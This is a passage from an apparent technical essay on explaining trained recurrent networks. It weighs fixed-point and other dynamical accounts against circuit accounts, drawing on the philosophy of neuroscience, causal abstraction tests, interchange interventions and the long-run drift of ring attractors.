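Linearising around fixed points leaves open which fixed point to use when the hidden state lies between several. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, train the stand-in together with the network. The stand-in has its own state a. At each step, a small auxiliary network looks at a and picks a point e, and the stand-in then applies the main network's own linearisation at e:

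a' − e = J(e)(a − e) + Jₓ(e)(x − x*),

where x* is the constant input used for the linearisation. The training loss rewards both systems for doing the task, and penalises the stand-in for straying from the network's path and e for not being a fixed point.

After training, the stand-in runs from the first step to the last without correction from the network. On the three-bit memory task and a task of adding up one of two noisy signals, it had lower error over whole trajectories than ordinary linearisation, which restarted from the true state at every step. However, the sequences were only 25 steps long. In a third test, on recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements, the stand-in used the same linear system at every step of every trial.

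On the three-bit task, training the two systems together also changed the network. An ordinary network had eight strongly stable points with saddles between them, while the jointly trained one had eight barely stable points and no saddles. This also happened when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary trained network. The stand-in therefore explains a network that joint training has made easier to explain, so its accuracy isn't evidence about the original network. On the other two tasks, joint training did not dramatically alter the fixed points.

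### Scoring a stand-in

The usual trajectory score is the distance between the true and predicted hidden states, divided by the size of the true state. Researchers can compute it after one step from the true state or after many steps without correction, and the two versions can rank stand-ins in opposite orders. For example, one stand-in for the two-unit network multiplies the sum by 0.97 at each step instead of 0.98. Another gets the sum right but multiplies the difference by 0.12 instead of 0.02. One step after a single input, the first is off by 1 percent and the second by 10 percent. After a hundred steps, the first is off by 64 percent and the second is practically exact, because errors in the difference quickly shrink toward zero. A one-step error of 10 percent, as in the sentiment LSTM, may therefore be harmless or may ruin a long prediction, depending on its direction.

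Agreement on the final answer is an easier score to understand, but it can overrate an approximate model that is given the network's true states. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, fitted a single matrix that predicts each hidden state of a sentiment network from the one before. The matrix approximates a Koopman operator, which describes nonlinear motion by a linear rule on a larger, usually infinite, set of variables. Its predictions led to the same classification as the network's own states in over 99 percent of cases. But each prediction started from the true previous state, which by the end of a review already contains the information needed to classify it. A rule that the next state equals the present one would probably score nearly as well.

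Naiman and Azencot report a trajectory error of 0.095, but they squared the distances before dividing. Without the squaring, the typical error is about 31 percent, compared with 10 percent for Maheswaranathan and colleagues. The matrix predicts the next state without the next word as input, so some of this error is unavoidable.

Scores based on variance can also give too little weight to directions that a network uses only briefly. Ceni and colleagues studied a two-bit memory network whose hidden state usually stays in a few dimensions but briefly uses others to switch from one memory to the next. A reduced model that keeps only the directions with the most variance may drop the ones the network uses to switch.

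Other scores compare where the two systems can go. For the three-bit task, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, started each network 100 times near every fixed point and recorded where it ended up. They used the results to make a table of the probabilities of moving from one fixed point to another, and measured how much two networks differ by the distance between their tables. This score ignores the speed and exact shape of the paths.

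Dynamical similarity analysis, which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the dynamics of two networks without relying on fixed points. For each network, it builds long vectors, each joining several successive hidden states, and fits a matrix that maps each vector to the next. It then rotates one matrix to match the other as closely as possible and takes the remaining difference as the distance, so two networks can count as similar even if they use different units for the same motion. The result depends on the sampled trajectories, so it can't reveal differences in regions those trajectories don't reach.

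### What trained networks share

The main argument for preferring dynamical explanations is that if many networks solve a task with different weights but the same pattern of motion, the mechanism seems to be the motion rather than the weights, which look like accidents of training. The universality study tested this argument on 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), with 30 random starts for each combination.

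The geometry of the hidden states varied with the architecture and the activation function. By one common measure of geometric similarity, a trained network could be more similar to an untrained one than to a trained one with a different activation function. The fixed points varied much less. On the three-bit task, all architectures had very similar patterns of fixed points and transitions. On a sine-wave task, the networks typically had a single fixed point for each frequency, with a slightly unstable rotation around it.

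Such regularities allow predictions about networks nobody has analysed. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, the line found for two classes generalises to a simplex of N − 1 dimensions for N classes, such as a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.

The universality was not complete, though. On the third task, which required adding up one of two signals, the fixed-point structure depended on the activation function. Plain recurrent networks did the adding with one slow mode, while gated ones spread it over many. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points (under 10 percent of the total), so their comparison excluded one of the most obvious ways two networks can differ.

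Later studies looked for differences between networks and found more. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a few types of reduced dynamics. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures for one task, and calls for checking many training runs before treating a feature as part of the mechanism.

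The broadest measurements come from Huang and Rajan (2026). *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports on 3,400 plain recurrent networks trained on four tasks, and compares networks that differed only in their random initial weights. Huang and Rajan measured differences in dynamics by dynamical similarity analysis, and differences in weights after matching up the units as well as possible. They measured differences in behaviour by testing the networks on sequences twice as long as those in training. In the table, feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal representations instead of relying on the random ones it started with.

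| What increases | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Network size | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The first row supports the argument from invariance, since harder tasks make the motion more similar across networks while the weights become less similar. The second row counts against it, because networks with stronger feature learning moved more alike on familiar inputs but behaved less alike on longer ones. A high similarity score on training-like inputs therefore does not establish that two networks will behave alike on other inputs. Huang and Rajan suspect that networks with stronger feature learning overfit the training task.

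Other evidence suggests that tasks don't require the shared structure. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that was linearly predictable from the activity of earlier networks. On every task, the resulting networks kept track of information without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. They tended to hold it in directions of activity that changed over time, and some did better than ordinary networks on difficult out-of-distribution tests. The common fixed-point structure is therefore partly a product of how researchers usually train networks. It remains a sensible first guess about an ordinary network, but researchers need to check for it in each one.

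### Inputs, transients and good fits

Finding fixed points requires holding the input constant, and the value chosen can change the result. In the two-unit network, a constant input of 0.1 moves the fixed point from s = 0 to s = 5. The eigenvalues stay the same because the network is linear, but in a nonlinear network they would generally change too. The fixed points of Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network exist only while the frequency input is on. By convention, researchers hold inputs that define the task condition at their actual values and set changing inputs to zero.

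Setting the input to zero works well for brief pulses, because the input is zero most of the time. It is harder to defend for text, where a new word arrives at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their sentiment analysis with the average word vector in place of zero and got the same results, but that average differs from zero by less than 0.008, so this was a weak check. A better defence is to run the stand-in on real sequences, where a badly chosen input should cause errors.

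Some computations have no useful fixed point. One example is a chain of ten units in which the first copies the input, each of the others copies its predecessor's last value, and the output is the sum of all ten. The chain holds an input at full strength for ten steps and then loses it completely. Without input, its only fixed point is zero, and all its eigenvalues are zero, which would normally mean that the network loses an input immediately. The eigenvalues are therefore misleading here, but the circuit explanation is short and correct. Ceni and colleagues expect long transients, in which the state never settles, to matter mostly in forecasting, and switching between stable states to matter in classification.

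Supporters of the dynamical view can reply that fixed points are only one tool, and that they can still run and score a reduced model of a transient. For the chain, though, such a model would need ten variables, so it wouldn't be a reduction. Smith and colleagues suggest using their own method to find the limits of fixed-point explanations, since the model it substitutes for the network should fail only where switching between linear systems describes the network badly.

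In many cases the state slows down without stopping. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, point out that minimising q numerically can't fully separate slow points from true fixed points. To tell them apart, they studied networks whose recurrent weights have rank one, meaning that the weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N, where N is the number of units. All feedback in such a network passes through a single number κ, the average of the units' activities rᵢ weighted by nᵢ. Its motion follows exactly from the weights:

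τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ + inputᵢ),

where τ sets the time scale and inputᵢ is the external input to unit i plus a constant. In networks trained to remember two numbers and add them, this equation showed an approximate line attractor along which κ still drifted very slowly.

The exact equation is also relevant to the most serious objection, which is that a good fit need not identify the mechanism. Naiman and Azencot's matrix had four eigenvalues above 0.99 in magnitude, and they concluded that the sentiment network uses several attracting directions where Maheswaranathan and colleagues had described one. Prediction scores alone can't settle which description is right. Part of the disagreement is about how slowly a mode must decay to count. The four eigenvalues correspond to time constants of about 10,000, 285, 172 and 172 steps. The earlier study had also found modes lasting around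 100 steps, but had limited its analysis to the slowest. The rest of the disagreement may come from the fitting, because a matrix fitted without the input words mixes the network's own dynamics with regularities in the reviews.

In a rank-one network, by contrast, the reduced model comes from the weights and has a separate term for each unit. Silencing unit i removes its term from the sum, so the same equation predicts the motion with or without that unit. But Haputhanthri and colleagues note that the analysis applies only to a limited class of architectures. For most networks, researchers have to fit or approximate the reduced model, and a close match to the trajectories does not show that the network works the same way inside.

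## Whether the two kinds of explanation answer different questions

A circuit explanation and a dynamical explanation might answer different questions about the same network, in which case no single test could settle which is better. Philosophers of neuroscience have debated this about explanations of the brain, and most of their arguments also apply to trained networks.

### Does an explanation have to mention the parts?

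Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, think it does, at least indirectly. In their view a dynamical model explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Without the mapping, the model merely redescribes what happens. Good predictions don't rescue it, because predicting something isn't the same as explaining it. (A barometer predicts storms without explaining them.)

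A dynamical explanation can meet this standard. The rank-one equation of Haputhanthri and colleagues meets it easily because it has a separate term for each unit. The equation s' = 0.98 s + x for the two-unit network arguably meets it too, since s is the total activity of the two units and 0.98 is the share of its value that each unit passes on. The case is weaker for the polynomial that Marraffa and colleagues fitted to a 100-unit network, because its coefficients come from a fit to trajectories and no term stands for a unit or a connection.

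Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, set a different standard, by which a dynamical model is good enough as an explanation if it accurately describes what was observed and predicts what would have happened under other circumstances. Their example is an experiment by Oullier and colleagues, in which two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers up and down at a comfortable pace. Their movements were out of phase while their eyes were closed, synchronised spontaneously when they opened them, and lost synchrony when they closed them again. The dynamical model has a single parameter, whether the eyes are open, and treats the fingers as coupled only when they are. It leaves out the retinas, brains and muscles that carry the signal.

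This explanation won't satisfy somebody who wants to know how seeing one finger changes the movement of another. But leaving out the parts lets one model cover systems with different parts. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, defends an explanation of this sort against Kaplan and Craver. Ross argues that it doesn't fit the mechanist framework and that it is a minimal model explanation, roughly one that accounts for a shared behaviour by showing which differences in detail don't affect it.

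The two-unit network and its variant with weights of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.02 are wired differently, but the equation for s holds exactly in both. The equation therefore explains why they give the same output on every sequence, which a reader given only the two lists of weights would have to work out. Explaining why silencing unit 2 ruins only one of the networks requires the weights, because the equation is the same for both.

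Chemero and Silberstein are pluralists and would probably accept this division of labour. They hold that people explain one system in both ways "with different questions in mind", and see no prior reason to call either kind more fundamental. Following Bechtel and colleagues, they expect mechanistic explanation to be harder in systems whose parts don't perform distinct operations and in systems whose behaviour comes mainly from nonlinear interactions. They say linear systems can always be split into subsystems. The two-unit network can be split this way, but its subsystems are the sum and the difference, neither of which is a unit. So even a system that splits neatly may not split into the components an engineer would list.

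### Equations whose variables are parts

A third position combines the two kinds of explanation. In *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe how biologists first take a mechanism apart and then put it back together in a computational model, whose variables or terms correspond to properties of the mechanism's parts and operations. They call the result a dynamic mechanistic explanation.

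One of their cases is an oscillator that Brian Goodwin modelled in 1965. A gene produces messenger RNA, the RNA produces an enzyme, and the enzyme helps to make a repressor that slows the gene down. With X, Y and Z for the concentrations of the three molecules, the model is

dX/dt = k₁/(1 + Zⁿ) − k₄X

dY/dt = k₂X − k₅Y

dZ/dt = k₃Y − k₆Z,

where the constants k set the rates and n is the number of repressor molecules that must act together to block the gene. The wiring diagram alone doesn't settle whether the concentrations will oscillate or come to rest. Goodwin concluded from simulations that an n of 2 or 3 was enough for sustained oscillation. Later simulations by Griffith put the requirement at around 9, which biologists considered unrealistic. Adding a nonlinearity elsewhere in the loop, for instance in how fast the molecules degrade, brought the requirement back down to plausible values.

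For decades, Goodwin's model had no confirmed mechanism. Biologists then found a loop of the same general kind in fruit flies, so the equations could be matched to physical parts. The flies' daily rhythm depends on a gene called *period*. The concentration of its protein rises and falls about eight hours after that of its RNA, and mutations that shorten, lengthen or abolish the daily rhythm do the same to the molecular cycle.

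The description "the two units excite each other" had the same problem, since it doesn't specify whether activity dies out or grows without limit. A diagram of the parts often needs equations before it predicts how the network behaves over time. This makes the combined position attractive for trained networks, where the equations are available from the start. But it doesn't make the explanation much smaller, because a model with a variable for each part of a 100-unit network just reproduces the network.

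Philosophers still disagree about how far dynamical and mechanistic explanation can be combined. *Moving parts* (2015) proposes that dynamical tools explain insofar as researchers use them to describe mechanisms, and that they also help researchers discover mechanisms. Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, likewise argues that some well-known dynamical explanations describe mechanisms. Barack (2021) disagrees, arguing that the models he discusses describe dynamical systems and that these are distinct from mechanisms.

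In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical ways to describe any system. He is more interested in what sorts of explanation each one gives, and how they relate, than in which is right. Beer and Williams (2015) used both to analyse a small simulated agent that had evolved to perform a categorisation task. An information-theoretic analysis isn't quite a circuit explanation, because it measures how much one variable reveals about another. A variable can be highly informative without affecting anything downstream. Still, analysing one agent both ways is better than analysing a different system each way, which would leave room for dispute about which system is typical.

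Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, an attention head or a circuit, as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. Researchers tend to start with a favourite object and assume that the behaviour is organised at the level where their method works. Anyone who finds a selective unit should check whether the rest of the population can do the computation without it, and anyone who finds a population-level pattern should check whether a few units are enough. Researchers should check the level again after working out the mechanism, because the stable pattern may be at a different one. For example, sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features, may produce different features each time someone trains one, while the subspaces that the features occupy stay much the same.

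One example from neuroscience needs both a dynamical and a circuit explanation. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues studied mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neurons in both hemispheres of a motor area were active throughout the delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, the activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. We can describe the recovery dynamically, as activity leaving a path and returning to it. Explaining why it recovers requires describing the circuit, in which either hemisphere can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

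### Causal abstraction

If the level of an explanation is a hypothesis, researchers need a test that works at more than one level, such as causal abstraction. The Stanford AI Lab introduces it with a network that correctly adds three numbers. Suppose somebody guesses that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the subtotal in a particular hidden unit, and then adds the third. The subtotal should then be 4 for the inputs 1, 3 and 5, and 9 for the inputs 4, 5 and 6. To test the guess, researchers run the network on 1, 3 and 5 but overwrite the hidden unit with its value from the run on 4, 5 and 6. If the guess is right, the network should answer 9 + 5 = 14 instead of 9.

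This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network gives the predicted answer, and it can be low even in a network that makes no mistakes on its task. Causal scrubbing also swaps activity between inputs, but it picks swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. In an interchange intervention, the swap should change the answer, and the explanation has to predict the new one.

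In the general theory of Geiger and colleagues, the network and the explanation are both causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each. A map τ translates the network's variables into those of the explanation, and a second map pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the explanation. The explanation is an exact abstraction if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same result as making the paired intervention on the explanation. Whether an explanation is exact therefore depends on which interventions are chosen.

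Earlier versions of the theory could deal with single units or groups of units, but not with quantities spread over overlapping groups. The sum s and the difference d in the two-unit network are exactly such quantities. To set the sum to some value c while leaving the difference alone, an experimenter has to set

h₁ = (c + d)/2 and h₂ = (c − d)/2,

where d is whatever the network would have computed at that step. Neither unit gets a constant. Each gets a new rule built out of the old rules for both. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to changes of this form, which they call interventionals, and this puts directions in the hidden state on the same footing as units.

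They also show that a certain broad class of abstractions can be broken down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. To get the equation for s, we rewrite the state as s and d, which loses no information, and then drop d. Dropping d is legitimate because the next value of s doesn't depend on d. A coarser explanation, such as one that records only whether a review is positive so far, would merge values.

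This theory also covers fixed points. Geiger and colleagues allow causal models with loops, and define a solution as a setting of the variables that satisfies all the rules at once. If each unit of a recurrent network is a variable, its update is the rule, and the input stays constant, the solutions are the network's fixed points. Their example is bubble sort, an algorithm that swaps neighbouring items until a list is in order. They abstract it into a looped model in which any sorted list is a solution. Like a list of fixed points, this model gives the end states of the process but not how the process reaches them.

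### The state-map test

A recurrent network repeats one rule, so for such networks the idea reduces to a short condition. Let F be the network's update rule and G the rule that the explanation proposes for its own variables. The explanation passes the state-map test if

τ(F(h, x)) ≈ G(τ(h), x).

Updating the network and then translating its state should give about the same result as translating the state first and then updating the explanation. The translated state τ(h) must also determine the output. Otherwise, a translation that sends every state to zero, together with a rule that keeps zero at zero, would satisfy the first condition perfectly.

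For the two-unit network, τ(h) = h₁ + h₂ and G(s, x) = 0.98 s + x satisfy both conditions exactly, at every state and for every input. Most real explanations satisfy them only approximately, and their errors can build up when they run freely for many steps.

A simple bound shows how far. Suppose the one-step error is never more than ε, and that G multiplies any existing disagreement by at most λ. At each step the old disagreement carries over, multiplied by λ, and up to ε of new error joins it. After k steps the total is at most

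ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵏ⁻¹).

If λ is 0.5, this limit never exceeds 2ε, so a good one-step score is nearly enough. If λ is 0.98, the limit can reach 50ε, and if λ is 1, it grows in proportion to k. Networks that retain information for a long time have λ close to 1, so a one-step score is least reassuring for them.

Researchers should also run the test after interventions, because a poor translation can look good as long as the network stays on its usual path. Suppose somebody claims that unit 1 holds the memory, and so uses τ(h) = 2h₁ with the same rule. Ten steps after an input of 1, both units hold about 0.41. The claim predicts that 2h₁ will go from 0.82 to 0.80, and it does. If we then set unit 2 to 1 and leave unit 1 unchanged, the claim still predicts 0.80, but the network gives 1.37.

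If the condition holds at every state, not just those the network visits, the test covers every case where part of the hidden state is overwritten, because overwriting only moves the network to another state.

### Scrubbing a direction

Although the claim that the sum carries the memory and the difference doesn't matter is dynamical, researchers can scrub it like a claim about heads or units. Suppose the two-unit network is run twice. Run A receives a 1 and then nothing, and run B receives a 4, then a −1, and then nothing. One step after the first input, run A is at (0.5, 0.48) and run B is at (1, 1.92). Their sums are 0.98 and 2.92, and their differences are 0.02 and −0.92.

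If run A gets run B's difference but keeps its own sum, its state becomes (0.03, 0.95). Both units have changed by 0.47, nearly their whole activity, but the output does not change, either immediately or later. Replacing run A's unit 2 with run B's has a very different result.

| What run A gets from run B | Output at the swap | Output ten steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| The difference, once | 0.98 | 0.80 |
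| The difference, at every step | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Unit 2, once | 2.42 | 1.98 |
| Unit 2, at every step | 2.42 | 2.39 |
| The sum, once | 2.92 | 2.39 |

The two rows for unit 2 differ because swapping it once and swapping it at every step test different things. After a single swap, unit 1 still holds 0.5 of the 0.98 that run A had stored. This trace then fades by 2 percent per step, as it would in the intact network, and so does the foreign value from run B. If the swap happens at every step, run A's own trace passes only through unit 1, where it halves each time. After ten steps 0.0005 of it remains. Meanwhile unit 2 keeps feeding in values from run B, until the network gives run B's answer. (With a fresh random run at every step, as in causal scrubbing, run A's memory would fade equally fast, but the output would be noise.)

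A single swap therefore measures how much of the stored information is in the unit at that moment, while swapping at every step measures whether the network can retain the information without the unit. An ablation result from a recurrent network is hard to use unless the paper states which method it used.

A single swap can also understate an effect. Suppose the output were s + 0.1 d, so the difference d mattered slightly. Swapping in run B's difference once would change the output by 0.094 at that step, by 0.002 at the next, and by almost nothing after that. An experimenter who scored the output ten steps later would conclude that the difference is irrelevant. But if new inputs keep arriving, as they do in text, swapping at every step would keep producing errors of about a tenth of the gap between the two runs' latest inputs.

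Scrubbing the difference does not test one part of the dynamical claim, the number 0.98. The scrubbed network still updates the sum with its own weights, so a false explanation with the rule s' = 0.5 s + x would pass too. An interchange intervention on the sum does test the number. From run B's sum of 2.92, the correct rule predicts 2.39 after ten steps, which matches the network, while the false rule predicts 0.003.

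Either kind of explanation can be tested by translating, swapping and comparing, and the results are on the same scale, so the view that no common test exists is too strong. It still applies to the choice of interventions. Permanently silencing unit 2 changes the rule F as well as the state, so the one-variable explanation doesn't cover it. Supporters of that explanation could add that 0.98 becomes 0.5 when unit 2 is silent, but they would have to get the 0.5 from the weights or from an experiment.

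This also brings the philosophers' positions closer together. Chemero and Silberstein expect a model to predict what would have happened under other circumstances. If those circumstances include damage to particular parts, a model can hardly succeed unless something in it corresponds to those parts, which is what Kaplan and Craver require. If the circumstances include only new inputs and new states, a model can succeed without that correspondence. Researchers who disagree about which kind of explanation is better may actually disagree about which interventions they care about, so it would help to list those interventions before comparing scores.

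### Several explanations, one score

More than one explanation may pass the test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

The equation for s already fits two different circuits, and one circuit can also fit two different equations. If we define u = eˢ, the rule u' = u⁰·⁹⁸ · eˣ passes the state-map test on the original network as exactly as the rule for s does. If the inputs are pieces of evidence on a logarithmic scale, the network adds up evidence on the first account and multiplies odds on the second. For most purposes, these can fairly be called one explanation in two notations, but someone who took the second literally and looked for a multiplication inside the network would not find one.

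A more flexible translation can be even more misleading. Suppose every input is 0 or 1. Because 0.98 is 49/50, two different sequences of the same length never produce exactly the same sum, so in principle one can recover the entire sequence from s. Someone could then claim that the network keeps a full list of its inputs, appends each new one, and computes their discounted sum only when it needs an output. With a translation that turns each sum into its list, this explanation passes the state-map test on every state the network visits. It also predicts the output, and gives the right results when an experimenter swaps sums between two runs of equal length.

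It is still a bad explanation. With 30 inputs, the translation has to distinguish about a billion possible sums that are on average 0.00000002 apart, so a tiny amount of noise would scramble the list. Remembering which input came when also happens almost entirely in the translation, not in the network. Sutter and colleagues (2025) object more generally that a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit.

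One partial defence is to test states that the network doesn't normally visit. If an experimenter sets s to a value that no sequence of 0s and 1s produces, no list corresponds to it, so the list explanation can't be applied, but the rule for s still can. Another is to fit the same kind of translation to an untrained network. If the explanation fits nearly as well there, its score comes from the translation.

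A third defence is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. This excludes both the list and eˢ, but it relies on the assumption that networks store their variables along straight directions, which won't always be right. A network may store a compass bearing as a position on a ring, in which case no linear function of the state gives the angle. Linear functions might give the angle's sine and cosine, but that would use two variables for one quantity. I don't think any choice of permitted translations is neutral, so a score from a state-map test should come with a description of the translations the researchers allowed.

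Sun and Toneva try to avoid the problem by asking only whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in its behaviour, assuming that the variants keep the algorithm. They then check whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The two networks score near 1 if there is no consistent difference, and 0 if each is always closer to its own variants.

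Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 transformers were right at least 96 percent of the time, so accuracy hardly distinguished them, but the method did. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, the four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves, and sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01 with each other.

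On the name-completing task, earlier researchers had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia family of models. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering what lay outside the published circuits. If those circuits leave out components that matter, some of the variants no longer run the original algorithm, and that error carries over into the comparison.

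## Predicting behaviour on longer sequences

Training only constrains a network's behaviour up to the length of its training sequences. Two networks with the same training score can behave quite differently on longer sequences, so a good test of an explanation built from training-length data is whether it predicts that later behaviour. Dynamical explanations start with an advantage because the network applies the same update rule at every step, so a researcher can run a description of its motion for any number of steps. The best evidence that this works comes from networks that remember an angle.

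### How a continuous attractor breaks

Ságodi and colleagues illustrate how fragile a continuous attractor is with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − w x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − w x₁]₊,

where [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero and the weight w is 1. Every state in which the two activities are non-negative and add up to 1 is then a fixed point, so the network can hold any value of the difference x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. For other values of w, as long as both brackets stay positive, the difference obeys

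d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (w − 1)(x₁ − x₂).

"The two units inhibit each other" is a correct circuit description whether w is 0.99, 1 or 1.01, but the three networks behave differently over long times. If w is 0.99, the difference between the units shrinks by about 1 percent per unit of time until they are equal. If w is 1.01, it grows by about 1 percent per unit of time until one unit has silenced the other. After ten units of time, all three networks still hold the original value to within about 10 percent. Much later, the network with w = 1 still holds the exact value, the one with w = 0.99 has lost it, and the one with w = 1.01 retains only which unit was more active at the start.

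A ring of fixed points, which can store an angle, breaks in more ways than a line. When Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a six-neuron model of how fruit flies track their heading, the ring broke into 2 to 12 isolated fixed points. Making the same change larger or smaller, within a range, didn't alter the number, so it depended on which weights went up and which went down. In a second model, the size of the change could also affect the number. The size also limits how fast the state drifts between the fixed points. Drift speed and the number of fixed points are therefore largely separate properties of a network, and they matter at different times.

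### Holding an angle for 256 steps

Ságodi and colleagues then looked for the same structure in trained networks. In the main task, the network received an angular velocity at each of 256 steps and had to output the sine and cosine of the accumulated angle. In a second task, it had to remember a target's position on a circle through a delay of 50 to 400 steps. They trained plain recurrent networks with three activation functions, and two gated architectures, LSTMs and GRUs. They used three sizes of each and trained ten networks per combination. During training they added noise to the hidden state, which favours networks that return to the ring after a disturbance.

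To find the ring, they ran each network without noise from 1,024 starting points, for 16 times the length of the task. They kept the stretches where the state moved at less than a thousandth of its top speed and fitted a closed curve through them. They checked the direction of drift at 1,024 points along the curve, identifying stable fixed points where the drift converged from both sides and saddles where it diverged.

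All the networks that learned the task had a slow manifold that matched the circular variable. It was usually a ring of alternating stable points and saddles. A few networks instead had a slow torus, on which the state circled continuously.

The bound on the error follows from the speed of the drift. If the memory never moves faster than v along the ring, it can't be further than t × v from where it started after t steps, so

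average error after t steps ≤ t × (fastest drift on the ring).

The trained networks stayed within this bound at step 256. The fastest drift also measures how far a network is from a perfect memory, because changing the update rule by no more than that drift would turn the ring into a continuous attractor.

The bound keeps growing with t, but two angles can't be more than 180 degrees apart, so the bound eventually becomes useless. By then the state has drifted to a stable fixed point and stopped. The error is the distance it drifted, which depends on where the fixed points are, not on how fast the state moved. With N evenly spaced fixed points, half of them stable, the largest error is 360/N degrees and the average is half that. Ságodi and colleagues state the 360/N limit without requiring even spacing, but it holds only if the spacing is at least roughly even. Twelve fixed points crowded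 into a quarter of the ring leave 270 degrees with no fixed point to stop the drift. In their trained networks, the average late error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, which is consistent with the theory.

Two networks can be equal at step 256 and very different later. For example, suppose the drift at angle θ is 0.01° × sin(nθ) per step. The ring has 4 fixed points when n = 2 and 24 when n = 12, but the maximum drift and the bound are the same in both cases.

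| Steps | Bound on average error | Average error with 4 fixed points | Average error with 24 fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.6° | 1.6° | 1.6° |
| 2,048 | 20.5° | 12.7° | 7.1° |
| 10,000 | 100° | 40.0° | 7.5° |
| Eventually | no use | 45° | 7.5° |

The two networks can't be distinguished by their error at step 256. But eventually the ring with 4 fixed points retains only which of two stable points the state reached, which is one bit, while the ring with 24 retains which of twelve. The difference is clear from a map of the drift around each ring, where the direction reverses 4 times in the first network and 24 times in the second.

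This is the clearest case of a dynamical explanation predicting something that performance at the training length doesn't determine. But Ságodi and colleagues also used data from beyond the training length to build their explanation, since they found the ring on the main task with runs of 4,096 steps. A stricter test using only training-length data seems feasible, because measuring the direction of drift at a point takes only one step once researchers know where the ring is.

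The late error could not have been predicted from a verbal circuit explanation. "Strong excitation between neighbours and broad inhibition" is a fair description of the six-neuron fly model, and it remains fair whether the weights are changed to leave 2 fixed points or 12. If the fixed points are evenly spaced, the average late error is 90 degrees with 2 of them and 15 degrees with 12. The full list of weights does determine the late error, but calculating it from them requires the same analysis of the drift.

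### Networks tested out to 2,048 steps

A flatter ring has slower drift, so by the drift bound it should be a better memory. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* that this prediction can fail over long runs. They studied a network in which inhibition divides each unit's input by a measure of other units' activity, and compared it with LSTMs, GRUs and a version in which inhibition subtracts instead. All the networks learned to track an angle from its velocity. The dividing network had a flatter ring and slower maximum drift than the LSTMs and GRUs. The subtracting network's ring broke into many stable points, yet its error on the ordinary test was similar to the dividing network's or slightly lower.

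When Gu and colleagues extended the task to 2,048 steps, the dividing network's error kept growing, while the other networks' errors levelled off. Gu and colleagues attribute the growth to diffusion, meaning that small disturbances push the state along the flat ring and nothing pushes it back. In a network with discrete stable points, the state first slides to a nearby one, which introduces a small rounding error, and then returns to that point after each disturbance.

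The drift bound assumes a run without noise. On a perfectly flat ring the bound is zero, but if noise typically moves the angle by 0.1 degrees per step, the typical error is 1.6 degrees after 256 steps and 4.5 degrees after 2,048. A forecast for a noisy network therefore needs the strength of the noise as well as the map of the drift.

In another task from the same study, the network receives no input during the delay and only has to remember a position on a circle. LSTMs and GRUs failed to learn it. The dividing and subtracting networks both formed rings of almost neutral points, and their errors grew in nearly the same way up to 2,048 steps. So the networks' late errors differed when their fixed points did, but not here, where the fixed points were similar. This fits the theory of Ságodi and colleagues, although Gu and colleagues used the fixed points to explain the error curves and did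 not publish a forecast first. Their counts also need some caution, because on the tracking task they often found more saddles than stable points in the dividing network. The two must alternate on an attracting ring, which makes their numbers equal, so either some of the points are borderline cases or the search missed some.

### Many solutions and a few graphs

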